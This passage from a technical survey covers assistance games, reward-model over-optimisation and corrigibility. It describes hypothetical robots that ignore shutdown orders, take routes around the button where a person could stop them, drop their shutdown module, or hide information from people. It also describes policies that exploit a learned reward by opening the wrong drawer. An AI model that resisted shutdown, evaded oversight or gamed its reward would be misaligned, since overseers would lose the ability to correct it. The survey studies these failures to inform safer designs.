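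They also replaced the drawer scorer with one that works from camera images. Its held-out accuracy was almost the same as before, at 0.87, but hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### How far the results extend to real robots

The evidence from *Goodhart in the Planner* is limited because all the robots were simulated, the scorers were small networks, most figures are averages of only 10 runs, and the human labels came from two people on two tasks. Larger reward models trained on more varied data might rank a planner's proposals better.

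Best-of-N selection is already improving results on physical robots. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. At each step, the model proposes several short sequences of movements, and a learned verifier picks one. This raised success rates by up to 13.6 per cent over taking a single proposal, across two simulated benchmarks and a real arm. Bakshi and Bose found that selection made results worse with a verifier trained on 500 synthetic comparisons. On the drawer task, choosing among 16 noisy actions gave a return of 530, compared with 755 for one noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every $N$ they tried.

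The difference may come from the training data. Park and colleagues trained their verifier on successful and failed attempts by the model whose proposals it would later rank. They also gave more weight to the moments when those proposals differed most, such as just before the arm grasps an object. Both choices train the verifier on the distinctions it must make during the search.

A physical robot can learn to exploit a reward model. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied training rather than planning, using Robometer, a large reward model that scores camera images, to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the true outcome instead raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a real arm, the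 policy trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 8.3 per cent before training.

Neither of the usual checks would have caught this. The success rate was rising, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to score correctly. Robometer ranked a success above a failure involving the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time.

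Luo and colleagues suggest a better check, which a designer can run before any training. For each kind of failure, the designer compares its average score with that of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will make it more common, even if successes score higher still. The check predicted the outcome in all nine studies where they applied it. However, the designer has to think of the kind of failure first, since a check for wrong drawers won't reveal that the robot has started slamming the right one.

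## Planning that keeps the uncertainty about what people want

A planner can take the learner's whole posterior over goals instead of one score per plan. It compares plans under many possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, and includes the value of what the person's next action will reveal. Waiting for an answer can therefore have a higher expected value than acting immediately. The argument for deference requires this, and it is impossible when the planner receives only a single score per plan.

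The posterior also helps the planner decide when to commit to a goal. *MindZero* (2026) describes the trade-off in a block-building task, where a helper that commits late is of limited use, but one that commits early to the wrong goal can incur a large penalty.

### The assistance game

The standard model for this design is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a Markov decision process with two players and a hidden goal:

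$$(S, A^H, A^A, P, \Theta, R, P_0, \gamma).$$

$A^H$ and $A^A$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals. At the start, $P_0$ draws a state and a goal $\theta$, which only the human sees. At each step, both players act and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$. The human's policy can depend on $\theta$, but the assistant's can depend only on the states and actions so far. To solve the game is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total,

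$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\Big].$$

If the human's policy is fixed, only the assistant has decisions left to make, and the goal is a hidden part of the world. The assistant's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent plans using its beliefs about a hidden state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of human and assistant policies also reduces to a POMDP, and that at least one best pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's posterior. In this model, the planner therefore needs only the posterior from the learner.

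A designer who used the reduction to compute both policies would have to program the human as well as the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible.

### How AssistanceZero works

POMDPs are very hard to solve, and earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues scaled assistance games to more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, using a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person sees a blueprint of a house. Either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players earn a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

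The algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero needs to know the reward and the next state that each move leads to. Here both depend on the hidden blueprint, so a neural network estimates what is missing. It takes the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
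- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- the total reward to expect from this point on;
- a rating of how promising each of the assistant's own actions is.

The assistant plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game:

1. Choose an assistant action with a high estimated value, giving a bonus to promising actions that the search has rarely tried.
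2. Draw the person's action from the predicted probabilities and work out the resulting state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals:
$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h'),$$
where $h'$ is the history including the simulated actions.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the search. Run the network there, and use its value estimate to update every action along the path.

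The assistant then favours the actions that the search chose most often. Since $h'$ includes the person's simulated action, the predicted goal changes during the search. The search can therefore give a high value to waiting while the person lays the first row of a roof, because the assistant can then place the rest correctly.

The network outputs ten probabilities at each of 1,100 locations rather than a full posterior over houses, so its output cannot represent that the walls will be either all stone or all wood. These probabilities are enough to estimate the reward for the next block, because each block is scored separately. The network can also revise its prediction for the whole wall once the person has placed one stone block.

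To train the network, Laidlaw and colleagues ran many games between the assistant and a fixed model of a person. They adjusted the network's action ratings towards the choices the search had made, and its value estimates towards the rewards that followed. They also adjusted its predictions of the blueprint and the person's actions towards the actual ones. The improved network then guided the search in the next batch of games. Without the memory layers, which carry information from one step to the next, the assistant's net contribution to the house fell from about 25 per cent to roughly zero.

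### What the assistant achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that learns from rewards without planning. The tests used a model trained to imitate people in place of a real person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
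| PPO, four versions | 72–74% | 191–203 | 0–7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| AssistanceZero, search removed after training | 80% | 158 | 27% |

PPO has to learn both what the person wants and what to do about it from the same noisy reward. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing or breaking blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. When the best PPO version was also trained to predict the blueprint, its share fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. A prediction of the goal seems useful only if a planner uses it.

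Removing the search after training did not hurt performance, because the network had already learned to make similar choices. The assistant then needs less compute to run, but it is harder to tell whether the safety properties carry over. With the search in place, a designer can point to the step where the predicted goals enter the decision. Without it, one network maps the history directly to an action, and the evidence that it still takes its uncertainty into account is its good average score. That score is weak evidence of how it behaves in rare situations, such as when a person tries to stop it.

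Sixteen people also tested the assistants. After building a house once for practice, each person built it four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions they needed. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would often break the rest.

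The study measured how helpful the assistant was, but not whether it would defer to the person or allow itself to be shut down. The game has no off switch and no way to forbid an action, so the assistant never had to choose between obeying the person and bypassing them. Its response to a broken block is encouraging evidence about how it learns the goal, but not about whether it would accept a command to stop.

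### How a small change to the reward breaks the guarantee

While trying to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which made the reward less noisy. The share of the house it built rose from 2.2 to 3.5 per cent. They warn that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so it can take those actions itself.

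Suppose a house needs 100 blocks and the person would place 60 of them. Under the shared reward, the assistant gains 100 points whoever places the blocks. If it is rewarded only for its own blocks, it gains 40 points, and could gain up to 100 by keeping the person away. The off-switch theorem assumes the assistant's payoff is the person's payoff, so the theorem doesn't apply to this second reward, even if the posterior and the planner are both perfect.

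Laidlaw and colleagues didn't report an assistant obstructing anyone. But the usual measures showed no sign of a problem, since the assistant's share and the completion rate both rose slightly. AssistanceZero itself kept the shared reward.

### The model of the person

To learn from what a person does, the assistant needs a model of how people act on their goals. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two were trained only to maximise reward, three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with tree search. The recordings came from just five people playing 18 games. The table compares both reward maximisers with the imitation and combined models that used all the recordings. A lower prediction error (cross entropy) means the model assigned higher probability to what people did when building alone.

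| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward maximisers built far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation models predicted people well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall. Those trained with the reward maximisers, which keep the mathematics simple by treating people as nearly perfect decision-makers, were the least helpful.

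People may also behave differently because they know a robot is watching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. With $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. A person who ignores the robot therefore makes two staples, and the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. A person who wants to teach the robot makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

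The robot can misread either kind of person. If it expects teaching from someone who isn't trying to teach, it will take two staples to mean that $\theta$ is below about 0.45 and give the true value no probability. The opposite mistake does less harm here. A robot that takes a teacher's choice of one of each at face value concludes that $\theta = 0.5$, but it still makes 50 of each. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that, in any game with shared payoffs, a robot that takes actions at face value does better with a person who teaches than a robot that expects teaching does with a person who doesn't.

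A robot can also be mistaken about which options a person had. If the only dry spot on the table was at the far end, putting the mug there is little evidence of where its owner likes it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that such mistakes usually harm what a robot learns, though in some cases they provably make no difference on average. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that inference can also fail when people are still learning what they want.

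A hybrid agent can pass its planner the full posterior over what a person wants and still lose the safety guarantee that the preference learner had on its own, because the posterior is only as accurate as the model of the person used to compute it.

### A learning guarantee that adds up

AssistanceZero has no proven performance guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for a simpler game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the person has a preference $\theta_t$ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

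They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi^H, \pi^A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H, \pi^A) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t, \pi^A_t).$$

For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$ (about 63 per cent), the efficient algorithms keep the regret over $T$ rounds to roughly $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the regret falls to roughly $\sqrt{T}$.

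No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 63 per cent unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This is because the assistant can have only one response ready for each action the person might take. With nine possible actions, it has to find the nine responses that together suit the most preferences, which is a known hard problem.

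The proof combines component guarantees in much the way assume-guarantee reasoning does. The person's algorithm computes a joint plan for both players and follows the human half. The assistant never sees the plan and has to learn its own half from the rewards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that

$$\text{total regret} \;\le\; \text{regret of the plan} + \text{assistant's regret in tracking it} + \delta T,$$

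where $\delta$ is the chance that the plan changes more often than a stated limit. A designer can replace the assistant's algorithm with any other that tracks a changing target well enough, and the bound still follows.

The safety property does carry over here, but under demanding assumptions. The person has to follow the prescribed algorithm, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who act as they please. The assistant also has to see the true reward after every round, which a preference learner normally has to estimate. If a learned reward model supplied the reward instead, over-optimisation could return.

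The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it can fail if preferences respond to what the players do. With ten preferences and nine signals, an adversary can hold the pair to a success rate of 50 per cent when the best fixed policies would have achieved at least 90. That is below even 63 per cent of what the best fixed policies would have achieved (about 57), so the regret grows in proportion to $T$. An assistant may well influence what real people want next, even though they are not adversaries.

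Finally, the bound applies to average reward, so it would allow one disastrous round in a million. It therefore doesn't replace a rule that the disaster must never happen.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that shares a person's goal will not always keep them informed. The paper studies games in which each player may see only part of the situation. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same reward, but would give the person more information.

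An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the person responds optimally. Suppose an assistant installs software, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, the person should skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, the person runs it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant switches the log on.

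Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which hiding information can pay:

- **The assistant knows something it cannot say.** A person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible. Its best action is to remove the incompatible ones from the list.
- **The assistant wants to learn a preference.** A person is choosing between two computers of the same type. The assistant disguises one as a different type, so that the choice reveals which type the person prefers, and uses the answer in later decisions.
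- **The person makes mistakes.** One of two options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. If the person errs more when the options seem closer in value, as in the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for the off-switch game, the manual gives an average of 3.86 and the summary 3.93.

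If the person and the assistant could communicate freely, the assistant wouldn't need to interfere in the first two cases, but real communication takes time and people can misunderstand it. Even free communication wouldn't remove the need in the third case, which arises even when neither player has private information. In a simulation with five products, when the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of them, effectively making the choice itself even though it had less information than the person.

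The first case is less worrying if the person knows the assistant's policy, because they can then work out from a shortened list which versions are compatible. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the policy and the rules of the game can still form accurate beliefs when the assistant interferes, but few users could know the policy of a large neural network that well.

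These results weaken the claim that the safety properties carry over, even when the planner receives an accurate posterior and shares the person's goal exactly. How well the person can correct the assistant depends on what they can see, and the assistant may have a reason to show them less. If the learned goal is also wrong, the hidden information may be what the person needed to catch the mistake. A designer who wants people to see every error message has to require it separately and accept that this will sometimes make the assistant less helpful.

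## Adding a shutdown rule or a priority order to a preference learner

Even a preference learner that plans with its full posterior defers only if its model of people and their possible goals is accurate enough. To make shutdown less dependent on that model, a designer can add a fixed rule that stops the robot whenever a person tells it to stop, or rank deference above everything else in the robot's objective.

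### A learner with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey analyzes a series of small games with a faulty preference learner. The robot starts by choosing between a modest option, worth 1 point to the person, and a tempting one, worth $2 - 52\theta$. The hidden parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the tempting option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. The person recommends an option, and the robot updates its beliefs about $\theta$ and picks whichever option looks best.

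With probability 0.1, a programming mistake has flipped a sign, and the robot values the tempting option at $2 + 52\theta$. It then expects either 2 or 54 points. Both are more than 1, so it takes the tempting option whatever the person recommends. If the person always gives the best advice, there are four cases:

| Robot's reward function | $\theta$ | Probability | Value to the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
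| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 |

The average is −1.05. The last case alone costs 2.5, and the other three would bring in only 1.9 even if each paid 2.

Carey then adds an off switch. On its way to the tempting outcome, the robot passes through a "button state", where the person can order it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it requires the robot to give some probability to the action being harmful, and with the sign flipped, no value of $\theta$ makes the action harmful by the robot's calculation. The average therefore stays at −1.05.

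### What a hard-coded rule fixes

Next, Carey gives the robot a hard-coded rule that makes it shut down whenever the person orders it to in the button state. The person can now recommend the modest option every time and order a shutdown if the robot goes for the tempting one. This earns 1 point when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. (A person who also used their knowledge of $\theta$, and allowed the tempting option when it was worth 2, would average 1.45.)

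The gain disappears if the robot can reach the tempting outcome by a route that avoids the button state. The faulty robot accounts for the rule and assumes that people occasionally give the wrong order. It calculates that nobody would ever want to stop it, so it treats any stop as a mistake. If it expects one mistaken stop in 200, with 54 points at stake, avoiding the button state is worth 0.27 points to it. It therefore takes the route around the button state, and the expected loss is 2.5 again.

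In this game, the rule guarantees that the robot always stops when someone gives the order in a button state. But this prevents harm only if the robot passes through a button state before it causes any, and the planner doesn't ensure that. For example, a mug robot with a wireless stop button might obey every signal it receives and still plan a route through a hallway with no reception.

An agent can also make shutdown less likely without going anywhere. Clark points out that it could make itself indispensable or influence the people who control the switch, without harming anyone.

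### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

If a designer gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, to remove the incentive for the detour, the robot shuts itself down at once whether or not it has the fault. The person then gets 0, which is better than a loss, but the robot is useless.

A more careful version is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It gives the robot the same score for shutting down as its expected score for carrying on. If the faulty robot's expected score for carrying on from the button state is 54 points, shutting down there also scores 54, so the robot gains nothing by resisting.

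However, this added reward makes the robot indifferent only once it is in the button state. If the detour gives slightly less reward than the direct route, the robot passes through the button state and the person can stop it, which restores the average of 0.9. If the detour gives slightly more, the robot takes it. Carey suggests that the second case is just as realistic as the first, because the robot might find another use for the shutdown button's parts or computing power.

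The same weakness affects any sub-agents the robot creates. The detour could also represent removing the part of the robot that carries out shutdown, or building a sub-agent that lacks this part. Under utility indifference, the robot has no reason to keep or include the part, so it will do without it for even a tiny saving.

The designer could instead set the reward for shutting down equal to the value of the robot's best alternative, including any detour. The robot would then be indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, so nothing would determine which it does. Letting the person break ties solves this, but shutting down would always tie with the best alternative, so the robot would ask the person about every decision. Carey objects that this defeats the purpose of giving the robot autonomy.

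Testing the learner before trusting it can also fail. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should first follow orders, then act on its own judgement only if its model predicts those orders accurately. Carey describes a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders.

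Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't construct such a system.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructs a safety layer for agents that maximise a utility function and proves that it works in a large class of non-hostile environments. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect key parts of it. Holtman warns that hostile environments may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

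### Ranking deference first

Nayebi puts deference into the objective itself. The agent's five goals each have a separate utility function, and the agent maximises their weighted sum, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. The weights in this example are made up, for a task worth between −10 and 10 points:

| Goal | Score | Example weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down without asking | 340 |
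| Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works | 230 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 220 |
| Caution | Minus the average change in how well the agent could still achieve a list of other goals, from 0 to −1 | 210 |
| Task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

The single-round theorem states that the best policy always asks first, tells the truth and has no side effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. To see why it asks, compare acting without permission with asking. Asking raises the deference term by $2 \times 340 = 680$. At worst, it also changes a true message into a false one (−440), causes the largest possible side effect (−210), and turns the best task result into the worst (−20). Those losses add up to 670, so asking still wins by 10. In general, the weights have to satisfy

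$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible task reward. Similar conditions protect truthfulness and caution.

(The switch-access term does no work here. As printed, the definition counts any state that follows a person's "off" as a shutdown state, so the switch always counts as working. The proof doesn't need the term, because waiting never disables the switch in this game.)

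This handles Carey's sign error if the error is in the task reward. A robot that values the tempting option at 54 would still ask, and the person would refuse, as long as the designer allowed for rewards that large when setting the weights. The robot's certainty about the goal and the person's error rate no longer matter. But a sign error in the deference score would reward the robot for acting without permission.

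The theorem proves that the agent asks, but it assumes, as a rule of the game, that the agent obeys the answer. A real system would therefore still need something like Carey's hard-coded rule to enforce a "no".

The agent also asks about everything, the outcome Carey rejected. In the file-deletion game, always asking lowered the payoff when the assistant couldn't share what it knew. Nayebi's version can avoid that loss because it allows messages, but a household robot would still need permission for every mug, even when it was sure of the answer.

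Asking for approval still doesn't protect people who approve everything. Nayebi gives an example in which every action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer always says yes. The agent meets all the conditions for deference, but the person loses 2 points each time.

### More than one round

Over several rounds, an agent might skip asking now to gain more later. Nayebi's multi-round theorem rules this out by requiring the advantage of asking now to exceed anything all later rounds could add. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the later rounds together can count nine times as much as the current one, so no choice of weights meets this requirement.

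Nayebi puts the limit on the discount factor at $\gamma < 1/3$ in the most favourable case. That limit seems too high, because raising the weight on caution forces the three weights above it to rise as well. All the conditions together give a limit of about 1/11, or about 1/100 if the smallest side effect scores 0.1. An agent with $\gamma = 1/11$ values a reward two rounds away at less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan even a short task. For agents with a higher $\gamma$, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work out the details.

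Even for very impatient agents, the bound on failures grows quickly with the number of rounds. It contains the factor

$$1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)},$$

which is 16,105 for five rounds at $\gamma = 1/11$. An agent that barely values the fifth round loses almost nothing, by its own measure, if it misbehaves there. A tiny shortfall in its total score could therefore hide a serious failure.

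The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents with a meter running from 0 to 1. If none of the failures above occurs, the probability that the meter ever passes $\lambda$ in $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/2T}$. Over ten rounds, the upper bound on the probability of passing 0.5 is 98.8 per cent, so the theorem offers very little protection against gradual loss of control.

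### Agents that the agent creates

Nayebi's multi-round definition of corrigibility requires every sub-agent to meet the same conditions as its creator. The theorem satisfies this requirement by definition, because the command that creates a sub-agent also copies all five goals to it. The agent therefore never decides whether to pass on the shutdown property, which avoids the problem with utility indifference.

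However, the guarantee covers only agents created with that command. An agent may also be able to get a helper by writing and running its own program or by hiring another company's agent. The designer would have to block those routes or extend the definition to cover them.

Someone might also tamper with an agent after it is built. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. This result is much like Rice's theorem.

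Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi describes a test based on repeated simulations. But the test passes an agent if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter, so it could pass an agent that misbehaves on one run in ten. A designer who needed a lower rate would have to set a stricter threshold and run more simulations.

### Large weights, strict orders and constraints

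Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, meaning that a lower goal counts only when the options tie on every higher one, as in alphabetical order. A weighted sum can reproduce this ranking when the agent chooses between definite outcomes, such as asking or not asking, but it can fail when the agent chooses between probabilities.

Suppose obeying a stop command is worth 11 points and the task is worth at most 10. One plan always obeys and earns 1 point for the task, for a total of 12. Another has a 5 per cent chance of missing the command but earns 9 points for the task, for an expected total of $0.95 \times 11 + 9 = 19.45$. An agent that maximises the weighted sum would choose the second plan, while one that follows a strict priority order with obedience first would choose the first.

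No finite weight removes this problem entirely. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces it to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, under which, if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is a disaster that no benefit can justify risking, there is no such gamble. The paper shows that preferences of this kind need two numbers. The agent compares options first by the probability of avoiding the disaster and then, if those are equal, by the expected reward when the disaster is avoided.

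In constrained optimisation, a common alternative, the agent maximises reward while keeping risk below a limit. To compare the approaches, suppose the mug robot can take a careful route worth 1 point, with no risk of an accident, or a fast route worth 9 points, with a 10 per cent risk.

| Method | Choice | Average task value | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict order, safety first | Careful route | 1 | 0% |
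| Risk of at most 5% | Each route half the time | 5 | 5% |
| Penalty of 50 points per accident | Fast route | 9 | 10% |

As the second row shows, the best policy under a constraint may have to act at random. It may also depend on where the robot starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions and sufficient discounting, a strict priority order always has a policy that doesn't randomise and is optimal from every starting state.

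The same choice arises when a developer trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm. Under a constraint, the developer maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A common way to do this is to add the harm score as a penalty and raise its weight while the policy exceeds the limit. The developer must choose an achievable limit and needs a fixed zero for the harm score, which comparisons alone don't provide. A strict order needs neither, because the developer looks for the lowest harm score available. Both methods optimise against a learned harm score, so over-optimisation can affect that score too.

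A strict order can also make an agent far too cautious. If staying still is even a billionth safer than moving, the mug robot never moves. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict orders suit only objectives that people would never trade off, which may be uncommon.

### Adding up separately trained scores

A weighted sum also requires the scores to be on comparable scales. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated rabbit that has one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Each module learns how valuable every move is for its own goal, and the rabbit makes the move with the highest total. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written it, the rabbit's overall performance dropped significantly, even though neither module had become worse at its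 own job.

Reward models trained on comparisons can have the same problem. Suppose both owners of the laptop prefer the detour, but one chooses it in 82 per cent of comparisons and the other, who answers more carefully, in 98 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model gives score differences of 1.5 and 3.9. Adding the two reward models would give the second owner about 2.6 times as much influence, only because that owner's answers are more consistent.

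Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, show that no method of combining modules avoids every such difficulty. They treat the modules as voters and apply a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem from the theory of voting. With three or more actions, no method has all of these properties:

- It works for any set of modules.
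- If every module prefers an action, it chooses that action.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Rescaling one module's values doesn't change the choice.
- No single module always gets its way.

A strict priority order lacks the last property, because the top module wins whenever it has a preference. For a shutdown rule, the designer wants this. Multiplying any module's scores by 10 doesn't change the order. Nayebi's weighted sum lacks the property about rescaling instead, so a developer who replaces the task reward model with one that uses larger numbers could break the ranking without changing the deference score. Clipping the new scores to the old range would prevent this.

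Simpkins and Isbell also give up the last property by adding an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each situation. The rabbit then performed equally well whether or not they rescaled the wolf module. But someone has to write the arbitrator's own reward function, which encodes how much danger a given amount of food is worth.

### Errors in the top objective

An agent often has to estimate its higher-priority objectives, and errors in those estimates can outweigh all the lower ones. Suppose the robot with the example weights compares two plans that both ask first. The true deference score is 1 for both, but a learned model gives 1.00 to the first and 0.97 to the second. The weight of 340 turns this error into a difference of 10.2 points. If the first plan is worth 1 point to the owner and the second is worth 9, the robot picks the first, because 10.2 is more than the 8-point difference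 in value. Under a strict priority order, an error of just 0.0001 would lead to the same choice.

Errors can also make the system less safe. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the probability of acting without permission, lying or causing a side effect is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the planner falls short of the best total score, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total, and $C$ depends on the safety margins. Suppose the smallest side effect scores 0.1. With the example weights, $C$ is about 1.1, so guaranteeing a failure probability below 1 per cent requires a learned total accurate to about 0.002, even with a perfect planner. Raising the weights widens the margins but also magnifies the errors. However large the weights are, the bound requires each safety score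 to be accurate to about 0.00004. Real failure rates could be much lower than this worst case, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

The abstract describes these errors as mean squared errors, but the theorem limits the largest error in any situation. That requirement is much stronger, because a model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in the rare case that a planner seeks out.

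A tolerance reduces the effect of small errors under a strict priority order. The method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) keeps every action whose estimated value on the first objective is within $\tau$ of the best, then chooses among those using the second. It provably learns the right policy if $\tau$ is smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values, but a designer usually can't know that gap in advance. With a larger $\tau$, small losses on the first objective can add up to as much as $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in the final policy, which is 0.1 for $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The method also doesn't guarantee safety during training.

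Alternatively, the designer can set a threshold, such as a 99 per cent chance of avoiding an accident, beyond which the higher-priority objective no longer matters. This lets the mug robot move, but ordinary learning methods can then fail. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that these methods build a good plan from the best decision at each step, which no longer works with thresholds.

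*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple example. A spaceship has to fly to another planet and back as fast as possible, with at least an 88 per cent chance of completing the trip. On each leg it can fly indirectly, which is slow but always succeeds; fly directly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time; or teleport, which takes no time but succeeds only 85 per cent of the time. The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which takes 14.5 time units on average.

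A planner that considers the return leg by itself chooses the direct route, since 90 per cent is above the threshold. It then has to fly out indirectly to keep the whole trip above 88 per cent, and this takes 19.9 units.

Small errors in these estimates also matter. Teleporting out and returning indirectly takes only 8.5 units but succeeds 85 per cent of the time. If the ship overestimates its success rate by three percentage points, the plan appears to meet the threshold, and the ship chooses it as the fastest acceptable option. This raises the chance of failure from 10 to 15 per cent. But with a single objective, a small error can only make the agent choose an option nearly as good as the best.

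Deference is easier to protect from such errors than the other safety goals, because ordinary code can record whether the robot asked before it acted. Carey's small verified module could supply the deference score without any learning. For language models, Nayebi instead suggests using the probability the model assigns to a stop token, which would put a learned quantity at the top of the ranking. Truthfulness and caution are harder to compute exactly. Nayebi proposes checking statements against retrieved documents and measuring side effects by changes in the model's internal state, but both methods can make mistakes.

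## Filters that block or replace the learner's actions

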